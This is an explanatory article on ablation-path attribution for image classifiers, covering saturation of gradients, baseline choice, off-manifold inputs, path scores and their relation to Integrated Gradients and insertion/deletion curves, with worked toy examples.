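# Ablation-path attribution for image classifiers and its failures on off-manifold inputs

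## Explaining an image classifier by removing parts of the image

Ablation-path attribution is a way to find which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) proposed it in *Ablation Path Saliency* as a common framework for several older methods that alter the image and record how the classifier's output changes. It gradually replaces the image with a neutral one, along what they call an ablation path. The intermediate images are unlike the photographs in the classifier's training data, and most of the dispute about the method concerns how reliable the classifier's output on them is as evidence.

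### Classifier outputs and attributions

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes such as "goldfinch" and "reflex camera". The raw scores, called logits, can take any value. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. An explanation usually concerns only the probability F(x) of the class with the highest score for the image x.

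That probability comes without an explanation. An attribution is an attempt to explain it by assigning each part of the input an importance for one output of the model. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a large positive value means that a feature strongly raises the output, a large negative value means that it lowers the output, and a value near zero means that it had no influence. Many papers call this "saliency". An attribution with one value per pixel can be drawn as an image, called a heatmap.

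### Why the gradient at the image is a poor attribution

The attribution method that needs the least computation is the gradient of F at x, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the output would change if that value changed slightly. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient equals the weights, and people have long interpreted such weights as importance. This interpretation works less well for neural networks, because the output hardly changes near a photograph that the classifier recognises confidently.

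In a toy example, let s be the contrast of a dog's head in a photograph, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (normal), and let the probability of "dog" be 5s, capped at 1. The probability reaches the cap at s = 0.2 and stays flat above that, which is called saturation. The actual photograph is at s = 1, where the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the head no importance, even though erasing the head lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

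Real networks behave much like the toy example. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random ImageNet photographs from black up to normal and plotted the probability that Inception, a 22-layer network, gave the top class. Every curve flattened, most of them by a fifth of full brightness. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the average effect over 2,500 photographs. They blended each photograph in from an all-zero image and recorded when the logit had completed 90 per cent of its total rise. On average, this happened 28 per cent of the way along for Inception-v3, 38 per cent for ResNet-50 and 49 per cent for VGG-19.

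The softmax causes part of the flatness. Ignoring changes in the other classes' logits, the gradient of a probability p equals the gradient of its own logit times p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99. But the logits also flatten in these measurements, and Sundararajan and colleagues found the same in the network's intermediate layers.

Sagemüller and Verdier attribute the noise in gradient heatmaps to this flatness. On a plateau, the remaining slope is mostly small fluctuations, and a heatmap that shows only relative importance scales them up to full brightness. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review of the medical uses of these methods, lists two main faults: saturation and shattered gradients, in which the slope changes erratically between nearly identical inputs.

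In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Inception gave a photograph of a reflex camera a probability of 0.9938 for the right class, but most of the pixels with a high gradient lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either Inception was using the background, or the gradient was picking out the wrong pixels. So they blacked out those regions and ran the photograph through Inception again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the background probably didn't matter. This is only one photograph, but they report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

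Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raise a further objection to gradients, which applies even without saturation. The gradient of a linear classifier is just its weights, which are the same for every image, so it can't explain the output for a particular image. The gradient describes the effect of tiny, arbitrary changes to pixel values, but someone who asks why a classifier recognised a robin generally wants to know what would happen if the robin were removed.

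### Removing a pixel means replacing it

Removing a factor to find out what it causes is a much older idea than neural networks. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some factor with a case that lacks only that factor. They identify 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features. In their account, each method is defined by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes the results as an influence for each feature.

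An image classifier with 150,528 inputs requires a value for each one, so pixels cannot simply be left out. Setting a pixel to black does not remove it, because black is also a colour. Training a separate model for every subset of the features would avoid this problem, and Covert and colleagues list methods that do this, but an image of 50,176 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176 subsets, far too many to train a model for each. In practice, removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. The neutral image that supplies the new values is called the baseline.

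Fong and Vedaldi considered replacing the removed part with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. They mostly used the blur, since the other two more easily create sharp contrasts that were not in the original.

It is hard to find a neutral baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues give an example from medicine: if a model takes a patient's blood sugar as an input, setting it to zero represents a fatal reading rather than a missing one. Their image examples show the same problem. Integrated Gradients sums the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore get an importance of exactly zero, however much the classifier depends on them. A blurred baseline favours fine detail, because blurring hardly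 changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried moving every pixel as far as possible from its original value. This avoids the blindness to one colour, but the resulting baseline resembles a crude photographic negative, which still contains much of the picture.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on images consisting only of a baseline and found that, for most of the baselines tried, the model confidently predicted some class. A grey rectangle looks empty to people because they are used to grey panels covering things up, but a network learns only from its training photographs, which may well have tied flat grey to some class. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) traces the difficulty to computer vision's lack of an unambiguous definition of a feature's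 absence, for which every baseline is a substitute.

A mask specifies which pixels to replace, and by how much. It gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 puts the baseline's pixel in its place. Writing x₀ for the original image, x₁ for the baseline and θ for the mask, the altered image is

x_θ = (1 − θ) x₀ + θ x₁,

worked out pixel by pixel. A pixel with brightness 200, a baseline value of 120 and a mask value of 0.25 comes out at 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 120 = 180. This is the convention of Sagemüller and Verdier. Fong and Vedaldi write masks the other way round, with 1 for a pixel that stays, so a comparison between the two papers' formulas has to swap θ for 1 − θ.

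### Images off the data manifold

Every possible 224-by-224 colour image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Almost none of these points are recognisable pictures, and choosing the values at random produces static. Natural photographs lie in a thin region of the space, which researchers call the data manifold, and the classifier is trained on examples from that region. An image outside it is called an off-manifold input or, in many papers, an out-of-distribution input. The classifier still returns a full set of probabilities for such an image, because the arithmetic works for any input, but no training example has constrained what those probabilities should be.

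The manifold is curved, so a straight line between two points on it will usually leave it. If the image is a sharp photograph of a bee, the baseline is a heavily blurred copy, and the mask is 0.5 everywhere, the broad patches of colour stay roughly the same because both versions share them, but the fine detail drops to half its strength. The result looks like a faint, sharp bee over a blurred one. Most people would still see a bee, but the classifier's output need not be halfway between its outputs for the two original images. The bee score might stay at 0.95 or fall almost to zero, or the classifier might favour a third class that neither image resembles. Sagemüller and Verdier compare this to a person half blended into a picture of a hallway, which looks like a ghost rather than a person who is 50 per cent present.

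The half-faded bee is only slightly off the manifold, since a soft-focus lens produces a similar effect, but a photograph with black squares over parts of it is further off. Picard and colleagues tested whether a baseline can remove information and still keep the image close to the manifold. Using the networks' internal features, they measured the distance from each altered image to its nearest neighbour among the training images. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training images.

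Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a grid of patches, correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution computed directly from this change would treat the blacked-out tissue as strong evidence of a tumour. The network may have used that tissue, but Sridhar and colleagues think it did not, because across many scans the errors leaned consistently towards "healthy", which looks more like a reaction to black patches than a judgement about any one brain.

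### Faithful and plausible attributions

Deciding between those two readings requires distinguishing an attribution's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier computes, and plausibility is how sensible it looks to people. An attribution can have either without the other. In a well-known example that Picard and colleagues borrow, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap highlighting the snow would be correct even though it looks like a failure. One highlighting the dog's face would be wrong, but it would probably persuade viewers because it confirms what they already believed about how to recognise a dog.

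The same problem affects tests that use human annotations. The pointing game, for instance, checks whether the brightest pixel of a heatmap falls on the object a person marked. Sagemüller and Verdier score their method with it, but remark that the misses may be the most informative cases, since a miss can mean that the classifier uses an unexpected part of the image.

Miglani and colleagues point out that there is also no ground truth for how important each input was to a given model, so an attribution's faithfulness cannot be checked directly. The standard substitute is to remove the pixels that the attribution ranks highest and see whether the model's output falls, but this again relies on altered images. The reflex-camera experiment was a removal test with a black baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that images with pixels removed are often unnatural, which could by itself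 lower the score. Their camera result largely avoids this problem because its score did not fall much.

When the output does fall, though, the cause could be either the loss of the object or the strangeness of the altered image. Researchers have responded in three ways. Fong and Vedaldi smooth the mask so that the altered image has no sharp artificial edges for the network to react to. Sagemüller and Verdier do the same along a whole path of masks, producing a series of images that a person can inspect. A second approach keeps the altered images close to natural ones, for example by using a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content. The third adapts the classifier. Developers can retrain it on images with missing regions or redesign it to ignore those regions. Sridhar and colleagues consider both options too resource-intensive for many uses, so they leave the network unchanged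 and fit a small correction to its outputs.

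## What an ablation path is and how it is scored

A method that explains a classification with a single mask must determine how much of the image the mask may cover. Fong and Vedaldi penalize the masked area, so the size of their mask depends on the weight of the penalty. Later methods let users set the size directly, but *Saliency As A Schedule Intuitive Image Attribution* (2024) argues that users then have to tune it to the objects in their dataset. A sequence of masks that grows from covering nothing to covering everything passes through every size, so nobody has to pick one. The 2024 paper looks for such a sequence, as do Sagemüller and Verdier, whose version is the ablation path.

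### The definition

An ablation path φ gives a mask φ(t) for every t between 0 and 1, where t measures progress along the path. It has to meet three conditions:

- φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1 at every pixel (boundary). The path starts at the original image and ends at the baseline.
- If s ≤ t, then φ(s) ≤ φ(t) at every pixel (monotonicity). A pixel may pause on its way to the baseline but may not go back.
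- The average of φ(t) over all pixels equals t (constant speed). At t = 0.3 the path has replaced 30 per cent of the image, where a pixel that is half baseline counts as half a pixel.

The simplest example is the straight path, which sets φ(t) = t at every pixel and so fades the whole photograph evenly into the baseline. At the other extreme, a path can replace the pixels outright, one at a time, in any order. Other paths fade some pixels together and others separately.

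Constant speed matters because the scores are averages over t. Without it, a path that changed only a few harmless pixels in the first 99 per cent of its time would get a high average whatever happened afterwards. The condition doesn't rule out any sequence of images, because any continuous monotone path can be turned into an ablation path with the same images in the same order. The masked area of a monotone path never shrinks, and no pixel changes while the area stays the same, so these pauses can be cut out and the masked area used as the new t.

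The path can serve as an explanation because it is monotone. If pixels could return, a path might remove the dog's head, restore it and remove it again, so the parts of the image would not disappear in a single order.

### The retaining and dissipating scores

Let F be the classifier's probability for the class it gave the original image. The retaining score is the average of F along the path:

R(φ) = ∫₀¹ F(x₀ + φ(t)(x₁ − x₀)) dt

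The expression inside F is the blend of the original x₀ and the baseline x₁ for the mask φ(t). In practice, a program averages F over a finite number of masks, running the classifier once for each. A high retaining score means the classifier kept its answer while most of the image was removed, so the last pixels to be removed were enough to support it. The dissipating score is D(φ) = 1 − R(φ), which is high when the classifier loses its answer early in the path.

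Suppose a photograph is made up of four regions of equal area, A, B, C and D, and a path fades them linearly into the baseline one after another, so each region takes up a quarter of the path. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1 while at least half of A remains, and 0 after that. If A fades last, it begins to fade at t = 0.75 and is half gone at t = 0.875, so the retaining score is 0.875. If A fades first, it is half gone at t = 0.125, so the score is 0.125. The straight path fades all four regions together, so A is half gone at t = 0.5 and the score is 0.5. Every path scores between 0.125 and 0.875, because half of A is an eighth of the image. The probability can't drop until at least that much of the image has been replaced, and it must drop once less than that much remains.

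In this example, half of A is both sufficient and necessary for the answer. If the classifier instead outputs "dog" while at least half of A or at least half of B remains, half of A is still sufficient but no longer necessary. The best retaining score is still 0.875, with either A or B fading last. To destroy the answer, a path must now fade both regions past half. Fading A and then B loses the answer at t = 0.375, for a dissipating score of 0.625. Fading them together loses it at t = 0.25, for a score of 0.75. So the best path need not fade the regions one after another.

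The probability can also rise as a path removes more of the image. When Fong and Vedaldi altered a boxed area at a truck's back bumper that another method's heatmap had highlighted, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The retaining score averages such rises with the falls. It also depends on the probabilities at the two ends of the path, so it is suited to comparing paths for the same image, baseline and classifier. A score of 0.6 for one photograph and 0.8 for another may only mean that the classifier was initially less confident about the first.

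### Ties and the contrastive score

Suppose the four-region classifier still outputs "dog" while at least half of A remains, but also does so whenever D is more than half faded and C is less than half faded. The second condition is an odd response to a faded region, and it never occurs while D is intact.

The order D, B, C, A still has a retaining score of 0.875. The order D, B, A, C reaches the same score because of the quirk. A is half gone at t = 0.625, but by then D has vanished and C is intact, so the quirk keeps the answer at "dog" until C is half gone at t = 0.875. In the original photograph, replacing A alone changes the answer from "dog", while replacing C alone has no effect. Judging importance by how late a region disappears would therefore wrongly make C the most important region.

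Nine of the 24 possible orders, including these two, tie at a retaining score of 0.875, so the score can't be used to choose among them. The nine are the six orders that end with A and the three that end with C and fade D before A.

The contrastive score adds a test on the complementary masks, 1 − φ(t), which keep whatever φ(t) replaces and replace whatever it keeps:

C(φ) = R(φ) + 1 − ∫₀¹ F(x₀ + (1 − φ(t))(x₁ − x₀)) dt

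The complementary masks, taken in reverse, also form an ablation path, which removes the regions in the opposite order. A high contrastive score therefore requires the classifier to keep its answer when the supposedly unimportant regions go first and to lose it quickly when the supposedly important ones do.

For D, B, C, A, the opposite order is A, C, B, D. The classifier stops answering "dog" at t = 0.125, so the dissipating score is 0.875 and the contrastive score is 0.875 + 0.875 = 1.75. For D, B, A, C, the opposite order is C, A, B, D. Removing C has no effect, and the answer stays "dog" until A is half gone at t = 0.375. The dissipating score is therefore 0.625, and the contrastive score is 0.875 + 0.625 = 1.5.

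Only three of the nine tied orders score 1.75, and all three fade D before C and A last. Without the quirk, every order ending in A would score 1.75, but the quirk lowers the score by at least 0.25 when C fades before D. So the contrastive score ranks A correctly, but the quirk still determines how C ranks against D.

C could get the top score of 1.75 only if the classifier also stopped answering "dog" once C was half gone, even with A, B and D untouched. But then C really would matter to the classification of the original photograph. This makes the contrastive score harder to distort, although a search over thousands of pixels has many more masks to exploit than this example does.

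### Two paths on either side of the decision boundary

Sagemüller and Verdier also optimise two paths together, so that one keeps the class and the other loses it while the two remain similar. If φ is the path that keeps the class and ψ the one that loses it, the quantity to maximise has the form

R(φ) + D(ψ) − λ · dist(φ, ψ)

where dist measures how much their masks differ and λ sets the weight of that difference. The distance has a minus sign because a larger gap between the paths should lower the total. With λ = 0, the paths have nothing to do with each other, and the result is simply the best retaining path and the best dissipating path.

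With a larger λ, the pair lies on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in image space where its answer changes. For the four-region classifier without the quirk, φ might have a mask value of 0.47 in A and 0.51 in the other regions at t = 0.5, while ψ has 0.53 in A and 0.49 elsewhere. Both masks replace half of the image, but the classifier outputs "dog" only for φ. The masks differ by 0.06 in A and by 0.02 elsewhere, so comparing them shows that the decision depends most on A.

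This comparison is useful only if the small difference corresponds to something in the picture. A real network may also change its classification because of a faint irregular pattern spread over the whole image, and a penalty on distance alone does not prevent that. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, 2026) presents a method that also follows the decision boundary, but without a baseline. The method explores the model's confidence at random to find the features responsible for the collapse in confidence.

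### Integrated Gradients as a derivative of the retaining score

Integrated Gradients is closely related to the retaining score. To see how, raise the mask value of pixel i by a small amount ε at one point t of the path. The pixel moves by ε(x₁ − x₀)ᵢ towards the baseline, and F changes by about ε(x₁ − x₀)ᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ. Without the ε, this is the differential of the retaining score: how strongly the score responds to a change in the mask at that pixel and that t. (In a colour image one mask value controls three colour values, so there are three such terms to add up.) The average of the differential over the straight path is

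(x₁ − x₀)ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) dt

Akhtar and Jalwana give the formula for Integrated Gradients, which in the same notation is

(x₀ − x₁)ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x₁ + α(x₀ − x₁)) dα

Substituting α = 1 − t shows that the two integrals are equal, since they cover the same images in opposite directions. Only the factor in front differs, so Integrated Gradients is the negative of the averaged differential. Masking an important pixel lowers the retaining score, so the pixel's differential is negative, while its Integrated Gradients value is positive.

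The averaging loses some information, because masking a pixel a little more might be harmless near the start of the path and harmful near the end, and Integrated Gradients gives only the mean. It also doesn't give a permissible change to the path. Raising a pixel's mask value by the same amount at every point along the path would violate the boundary conditions and, without a compensating reduction in other pixels, the constant-speed condition.

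### The axioms of path attribution

Integrated Gradients is a path attribution method. For a path γ from the baseline x₁ to the image x₀, the attribution of pixel i is the integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ times the rate at which the path changes that pixel. By the chain rule, these products sum over all pixels to the rate at which F changes along the path. The attributions therefore sum to F(x₀) − F(x₁), the difference in output between the image and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for every smooth path.

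The theory of path methods comes from research on how to divide a shared cost. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that path methods and their mixtures are the only methods that satisfy completeness and two other axioms: an input that never affects the output receives zero, and the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate attributions. Akhtar and Jalwana cite Lundstrom and colleagues, who noted that the functions deep networks compute behave differently from cost functions. The claimed properties therefore need to be checked separately for image classifiers.

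The axioms also leave the choice of path open. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line to satisfy symmetry, the requirement that inputs with the same role and the same values receive the same attribution. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) describes two alternatives: blurring the image progressively, and bending the line to avoid points with sharp gradients. It reports that the choice strongly affects the attributions and that no one had established which path is better.

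The quirky classifier shows how strong the effect can be. Since gradients are useless on an output that jumps from 1 to 0, let s rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as a region fades, and write s_A, s_C and s_D for its value in regions A, C and D. A smooth version of the classifier is then

F = 1 − s_A(1 − s_D(1 − s_C))

The probability falls as A disappears, except to the extent that D is gone and C is still present. Integrating along four different paths gives these attributions:

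| Path | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5/6 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1 |
| D, B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D, B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, D, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All four satisfy completeness and correctly give B zero, but they differ in whether they credit A or C. The straight path gives D a negative value because D's presence suppresses the quirk. The path that fades A first gives D an even more negative value, because the classifier stops detecting the dog when A is removed, detects it again when D is removed, and stops again when C is removed.

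Path attribution computes an attribution from the gradients along a path that is either fixed in advance or constructed by a fixed rule. In the ablation-path method, Sagemüller and Verdier search for the path itself, and the order in which it replaces the pixels is the explanation.

Completeness also conflicts with another reasonable requirement. In an example adapted from Akhtar and Jalwana, a model has two inputs, u and v. Its output is u + 4v + 1 when both are at most 1, and 4u + v + 1 when both are above 1. At u = v = 1.5, u has the larger weight, so one might expect it to matter more. But Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero spends two thirds of its path in the lower range, where v has the larger weight, and it assigns 3 to u and 4.5 to v. At u = v = 4, where the weights are the same as at 1.5, it assigns 13 to u and 7 to v. (The original example has a slightly different constant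 and prints other scores, which don't add up to the change in output.)

Srinivas and Fleuret, who first pointed out this behaviour, proved that in general no attribution for a piecewise linear function can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Weak dependence means that the input affects the attribution only through the linear piece it lies in. Whether the scores in the example are wrong depends on what they are meant to measure, because the input v accounted for more of the rise from zero to 1.5, while u has more influence on small changes at the end.

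Akhtar and Jalwana's solution is to choose a baseline in the same linear piece as the input. In the example, a baseline of u = v = 3 always gives attributions in the ratio 4 to 1. For a real network, they look for a baseline that has nearly the same logits as the image but differs from it by at least some minimum amount at every pixel. Such a baseline would be of little use for an ablation path, because the classifier's output would be nearly the same at both ends and there would be no lasting loss of the class to locate. Completeness also implies that the attributions for those logits add up to roughly zero.

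Henry objects that Integrated Gradients often accumulates noisy gradients from the saturated part of the path. The retaining score is less affected because it averages probabilities, and small fluctuations on a plateau hardly change the average. However, an optimiser that improves the path by following gradients still has to deal with noisy gradients.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Any heatmap defines an ablation path, which replaces the pixels one at a time from least to most important. After a fraction t of the pixels have been replaced, the mask is 1 at those pixels and 0 at the others, so its average is t. With 50,176 pixels, the steps are small enough to ignore. The path depends only on the pixels' order, so doubling every value in the heatmap leaves it unchanged. Pixels with equal values need a tie-breaking rule.

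Researchers already used the retaining score of this path to compare heatmaps. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced insertion and deletion curves in 2018. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and plots the class probability as pixels return, most important first. This is the heatmap's path in reverse, so the area under the curve equals the path's retaining score. A deletion curve starts from the original image and plots the probability as pixels disappear, most important first. It follows the path with the opposite order of removal, and the area under it is 1 minus that path's dissipating score.

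It follows that the contrastive score of a heatmap's path is

1 + (area under the insertion curve) − (area under the deletion curve)

For the order D, B, C, A, the areas are 0.875 and 0.125, which again gives 1.75. For D, B, A, C, they are 0.875 and 0.375, which gives 1.5. The equation requires both curves to use the same baseline, but Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image and replaced deleted pixels with a constant.

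Because of this equivalence, ablation paths can be compared on the same scale with heatmaps from quite different methods. A path optimised for the retaining score is therefore also optimised for something very close to the insertion test, so a good result on that test is weak evidence that the path's explanation is faithful. Integrated Gradients has no such advantage, because its formula contains neither area.

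### Masks at the decision boundary

The single masks of Fong and Vedaldi are also related to ablation paths. They describe two optimisation problems, which they call games. In the notation used here, with |θ| for the average value of a mask θ, the deletion game minimises

λ|θ| + F(x_θ)

and so looks for a small region whose removal makes the probability fall. The preservation game minimises

λ|1 − θ| − F(x_θ)

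and looks for a small region that is enough to keep the probability high. In the deletion game, the learned masks often covered only part of an object, such as the face of a Pekinese or the upper half of a truck. For a photograph of a CD player, the mask left out the neighbouring speakers, which other methods had highlighted too.

The connection with paths is exact for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1. If a path crosses the decision boundary once, F is 1 up to the crossing and 0 afterwards. The retaining score is then the value of t at the crossing, which equals the area of the mask there by the constant-speed condition. Maximising the retaining score means finding the largest mask that keeps the class, or equivalently the smallest unmasked region that preserves it. Maximising the dissipating score means finding the smallest mask that loses the class.

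If the path crosses the boundary more than once, the retaining score is the total share of the path on which the classifier keeps the class. This share cannot exceed the area of the largest mask on the path that keeps the class, because the classifier loses the class at every later mask. It equals that area only if the classifier also keeps the class at every earlier point. A mask can win the preservation game, however, even if the class disappears and returns on the path from the original image to that mask.

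The preservation game has the same tie as the retaining score, so it does not favour A over C. The quirky classifier still answers "dog" when half of A is kept, and also when a little over half of C is kept and everything else is removed.

The equivalence holds less closely with real probabilities. Fong and Vedaldi find a single mask by trading area against probability at a rate set by λ. The retaining score weights all areas equally, so it needs no λ. A mask that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 can be a good solution to the deletion game, but on a path it contributes only one value to the average.

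In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) optimise soft masks that keep the pixels sufficient for a model's response. They found that different network architectures often relied on different sufficient pixels, even when the masks preserved the response about equally well. A region sufficient for one network may therefore not be sufficient for another, which is a reason to check an explanation against the network as well as the picture.

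### Random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published alongside the insertion and deletion curves, resembles the path scores because it also averages the classifier's output over masked images. It draws many random masks and gives each pixel the average probability over the masks that keep it. But the masks do not form a sequence, because one mask may restore what another removed. Their areas vary around a fixed average instead of running from 0 to 1, and RISE does not search for a mask that gives an especially high or low output. No choice of ablation path turns the retaining score into the RISE formula.

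Suppose random masks for the four-region classifier keep each region independently with probability one half. Without the quirk, RISE scores A at 1 and every other region at 0.5. With the quirk, A stays at 1, C rises to 0.75, B rises to 0.625, and D stays at 0.5. B has no influence on the output, and its score of 0.625 is how often the classifier outputs "dog" over all the masks. C's score rises only in proportion to how often random masks trigger the quirk, whereas a search for the best retaining path can put C first after finding a single sequence of images that triggers it.

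## How an ablation path is computed and read as a heatmap

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, which can be removed in far too many orders to try them all, so Sagemüller and Verdier start with a simple path and improve it by projected gradient ascent. Each round changes the path in the direction that raises its score, then corrects the result so that it meets the conditions for an ablation path again. The program stores about 20 masks at evenly spaced values of t, or about a million mask values for an image of this size.

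### One round of the search

The search begins with the straight path, where all pixels share the same mask value at any given t. For each mask, the program blends the photograph with the baseline, runs the classifier and computes the gradient of the class probability. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between baseline and photograph gives the differential of the retaining score. In the first round, these are the values that Integrated Gradients would average, but with the opposite sign. The path search keeps them separate for each t, so an update can raise a pixel's mask value at one t and lower it at another.

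In an image with four equal regions, A to D, the differential at t = 0.5 might be −0.9 for A and −0.1 for each of the others. Masking any region lowers the score, so following the gradient directly would lower every mask value and keep more of the image, which the constant-speed condition forbids. The program therefore subtracts the average, −0.3, leaving −0.6 for A and +0.2 for each of the others. These values sum to zero, so the update shifts masking from A to the other regions without changing the total. With a step size of 0.1, the mask value falls from 0.5 to 0.44 in A and rises to 0.52 elsewhere. To search for a path that loses the class, the program reverses the signs of this step.

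For a real image, the updated mask is usually speckled because the gradient is noisy. A smoothing filter averages each mask value with its neighbors so that the path removes connected areas.

Even a smooth mask may have values near 0.5 over much of the image, and half-blended pixels make it hard to tell which parts the classifier needs. The next operation therefore pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The S-shaped function θ²(3 − 2θ), for example, leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged but turns 0.44 into 0.41 and 0.52 into 0.53. Over many rounds, these small shifts leave most pixels either almost entirely kept or almost entirely replaced.

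If the program optimises a boundary-straddling pair of paths, one that keeps the class and one that loses it, it also moves each mask slightly towards the other path's mask at the same t. Differences that do not affect the classifier's output shrink from round to round, while the gradient keeps restoring those that do.

Up to this point the program has changed each mask separately, so the mask values of one pixel at successive points might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. That pixel would move back toward the photograph before moving toward the baseline again. The program makes the path monotone by levelling the dip, for instance to 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.7. It then clamps the masks, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because a value of 1.1 would push a pixel past the baseline.

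The last operation restores constant speed, so that the mask at each t covers a fraction t of the image. Suppose a path has four masks, at t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which now cover 0, 20, 60 and 100 per cent of the image. The mask at t = 1/3 should cover 33.3 per cent, so the program replaces it with a mixture one third of the way from the 20 per cent mask to the 60 per cent mask. Mixing neighbouring masks keeps the path monotone.

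These corrections can undo part of the update's gain. The sharpening function also does not depend on the classifier, so the score can fall in some rounds.

### Why the search may miss the best path

The set of ablation paths is convex, meaning that the average of any two ablation paths is also an ablation path. But finding the highest-scoring path is a convex problem only if the average of any two paths scores at least as high as the average of their scores, and neural networks don't guarantee this.

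Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" while at least half of A or at least half of B remains. The orders C, D, B, A and C, D, A, B both have the best possible retaining score, 0.875. Their average fades C, then D, then A and B together. The classifier stops outputting "dog" on this path at t = 0.75, so the path scores only 0.75. Because worse paths separate these two, a search that climbs towards one will not find the other. Here they are equally good, but in a real network the search may stop at a path that scores well below the best one. The straight path treats A and B alike, so small irregularities in the gradient can decide which one the heatmap highlights.

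The search takes about 50 rounds of about 20 classifier evaluations each. This comes to about 1,000 evaluations per photograph, and each evaluation includes a gradient. The contrastive score and paired paths roughly double this number because they use two masks for every t. Integrated Gradients follows one fixed path once, so with the same 20 points it would take as much computation as a single round.

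### From a path to a heatmap

A path has a whole mask for every t, and a heatmap has only one value per pixel. The simplest reduction is to average the masks over t and subtract the result from 1, so that the pixels removed last get the highest values. (On a path that loses the class early, the important pixels go first, so the average itself serves as the heatmap.)

The average reflects the order of removal, not the effect of each removal. If only A matters to the classifier and the path removes D, B, C and A in turn, the averages are 0.875 for A, 0.625 for C, 0.375 for B and 0.125 for D. The heatmap therefore ranks B, C and D as clearly as it would if the classifier used them. The constant-speed condition also gives the heatmap a mean of 0.5 for every photograph, so its overall brightness does not indicate how much of the image the classifier needs.

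Another reduction uses only the mask at the class transition, where the classifier stops giving the original answer. For the same path, this happens at t = 0.875, when only half of A remains, so the heatmap is blank except in A. This reduction shows more directly what was enough to keep the class, but it discards the rest of the path and works well only if there is exactly one transition.

The quirky classifier, which also outputs "dog" when D has mostly faded but C has not, has three transitions on the path A, D, B, C. It stops outputting "dog" at t = 0.125, starts again at 0.375 and stops again at 0.875. At the first stop, everything except half of A remains in the image, and at the last, only half of C remains. The two heatmaps share only part of C, and neither one alone would show that the "dog" label had disappeared and returned. If the classifier still labels the baseline "dog", there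 may be no transition. A probability threshold, such as 0.5, would then produce a heatmap only if the probability fell that far.

Contrastive averaging takes a boundary-straddling pair of paths, φ, whose masks keep the class, and ψ, whose masks lose it, and averages ψ(t) − φ(t) over t to produce the heatmap. A pixel gets a high value if ψ masks it more than φ does. The subtraction removes whatever the two paths have in common, including most of the arbitrary ranking of B, C and D in the averaged heatmap.

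The comparison has its own distortions. Both masks cover the same area, so their differences add up to zero, and highlighting A forces negative values elsewhere. If the difference is 0.06 in A and −0.02 in the other regions, the negative values only balance the total and don't mean that those regions count against "dog". The comparison also needs masks on both sides of the decision boundary. If half of A decides the answer, all masks in the first eighth of the path fall on one side and all masks in the last eighth fall on the other, so the differences there are uninformative.

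Redundant evidence causes another error. For the classifier that needs half of A or half of B, the keeping path at t = 0.5 could have mask values of 0.47 in A and 0.51 elsewhere. The losing path could have 0.53 in A, 0.51 in B and 0.48 in C and D. The difference in B is zero, so B looks irrelevant, although restoring B alone would make the classifier predict the class again.

### How the baseline changes the result

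Sagemüller and Verdier tried two sizes of blur for the baseline. The heatmap depends on the size, partly because a path can only test the details that the blur removes. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of regular stripes with period P by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). As an illustration, blurs with widths of 5 and 20 pixels would both erase fur with a period of 8 pixels almost completely, but a pattern with a period of 60 pixels would keep 87 per cent of its contrast under the narrow blur and only 11 per cent under the wide one. With the narrow blur, the path can therefore test the classifier's use of fine texture but hardly its use of broad patches of colour.

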